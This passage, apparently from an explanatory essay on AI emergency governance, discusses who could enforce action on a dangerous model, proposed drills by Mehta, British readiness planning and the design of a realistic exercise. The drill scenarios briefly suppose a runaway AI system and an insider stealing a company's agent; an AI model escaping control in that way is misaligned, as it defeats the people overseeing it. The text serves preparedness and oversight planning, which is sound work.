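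Escalation is useful only if it ends with someone who has the authority to act. The most serious American cases would go to the President, who can restrict exports but has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model at home. Internationally, even the IAEA depends on the UN Security Council to enforce its findings. Its board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until after the country tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. An AI institution that took its cases to the Council would face a harder problem, because the United States and China can both veto its resolutions.

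Drills could expose such faults before a real emergency does. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team plays an attacker or a runaway system and another responds. In one, an insider tries to steal a company's internal agent, and in another, several companies' models improve sharply at the same time. The organisers would time how long the responders took to sort the report and how long the breach lasted, and compare the results with today's arrangements. The proposal has no results yet.

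Governments already test their readiness for other emergencies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and a separate team challenged the findings for the first time. But the British risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, and the researchers found no named body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments.

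A drill would have to include the awkward parts of a real case, because the organisers would learn little from one in which the evidence was clear and everyone was already in the room. For Heron, they could send an ambiguous test result on a Friday evening, classify half of it, and make the minister's own department one of the model's customers.
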